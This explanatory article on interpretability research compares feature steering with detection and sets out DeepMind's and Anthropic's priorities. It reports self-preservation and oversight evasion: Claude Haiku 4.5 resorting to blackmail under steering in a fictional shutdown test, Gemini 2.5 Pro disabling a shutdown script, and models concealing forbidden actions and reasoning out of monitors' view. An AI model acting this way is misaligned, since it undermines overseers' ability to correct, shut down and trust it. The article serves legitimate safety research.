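Researchers normally judge whether a feature makes a good detector by looking at the texts that activate it. Using those texts to predict which feature would steer was barely better than guessing, and adding the connections to later features helped only modestly. The team chose groups with exactly one effective feature, so the experiment doesn't show how often good detectors fail to steer in general. The researchers also describe the results as preliminary, and the sample was only ten groups.

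In a safety test, researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could prevent this by blackmail. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. The researchers steered it with several features related to desperation, and only one made it resort to blackmail. That feature fed into other features about acting on desperation, whereas the rest mainly fed into features about discussing it.

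A monitor that reads the wrong feature might raise an alarm whenever a user writes a novel about a desperate character. A steering test can help to pick a better feature, but it isn't sufficient, because strong steering can cause behaviour that the feature never causes at its usual strength.

The opposite mismatch is possible as well. If later layers ignore some direction $n$, then the vectors $v$ and $v + n$ steer equally well. As a detector, however, $v + n$ gives the score

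$$(v + n)\cdot h = v\cdot h + n\cdot h,$$

and if ordinary texts vary a lot along $n$, the second term can drown out the first. Researchers can therefore reasonably end up with two different vectors for the same concept.

### The views of two interpretability teams

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic study how models work internally. Both have moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards methods with practical uses.

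In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and their DeepMind colleagues (2025) advise researchers to pick a concrete task and try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They consider a more complicated method worth using only if it does better on the task. They learned this partly from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They had expected probes built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

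They see a particular role for steering where better training data is hard to get, such as when test scenarios must be realistic enough to fool a capable model. But they acknowledge that it is hard to prove a steered model misbehaves because it is less aware of the test rather than because of a side effect. In Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. Picking whichever vector caused the most misbehaviour would have biased the result, so researchers need another way to judge whether a vector has really suppressed the model's awareness of the test.

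The DeepMind team no longer believes that evidence from inside a model is inherently more rigorous than evidence from its text. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers could test this without using its activations. They stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied.

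Anthropic's team is now more worried that this kind of reading will stop working. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators then want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

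The two positions are largely compatible. The investigation of Gemini succeeded because the model's confusion was visible in the text it produced. If this is not the case for future models, the method on DeepMind's list that takes the least effort will often fail, and researchers will have to try probing or steering sooner. DeepMind's advice to compare every method with simple alternatives would still apply.

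Lindsey also warns that some newer tools, which translate activations into written descriptions, are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them. These tools can reveal something that nobody thought to look for, but they can also produce a plausible description that is wrong, and there is no fixed list of answers against which to count their mistakes. A probe that only detects whether a request is about building a weapon can't reveal anything unexpected, but developers can measure how often it is wrong.
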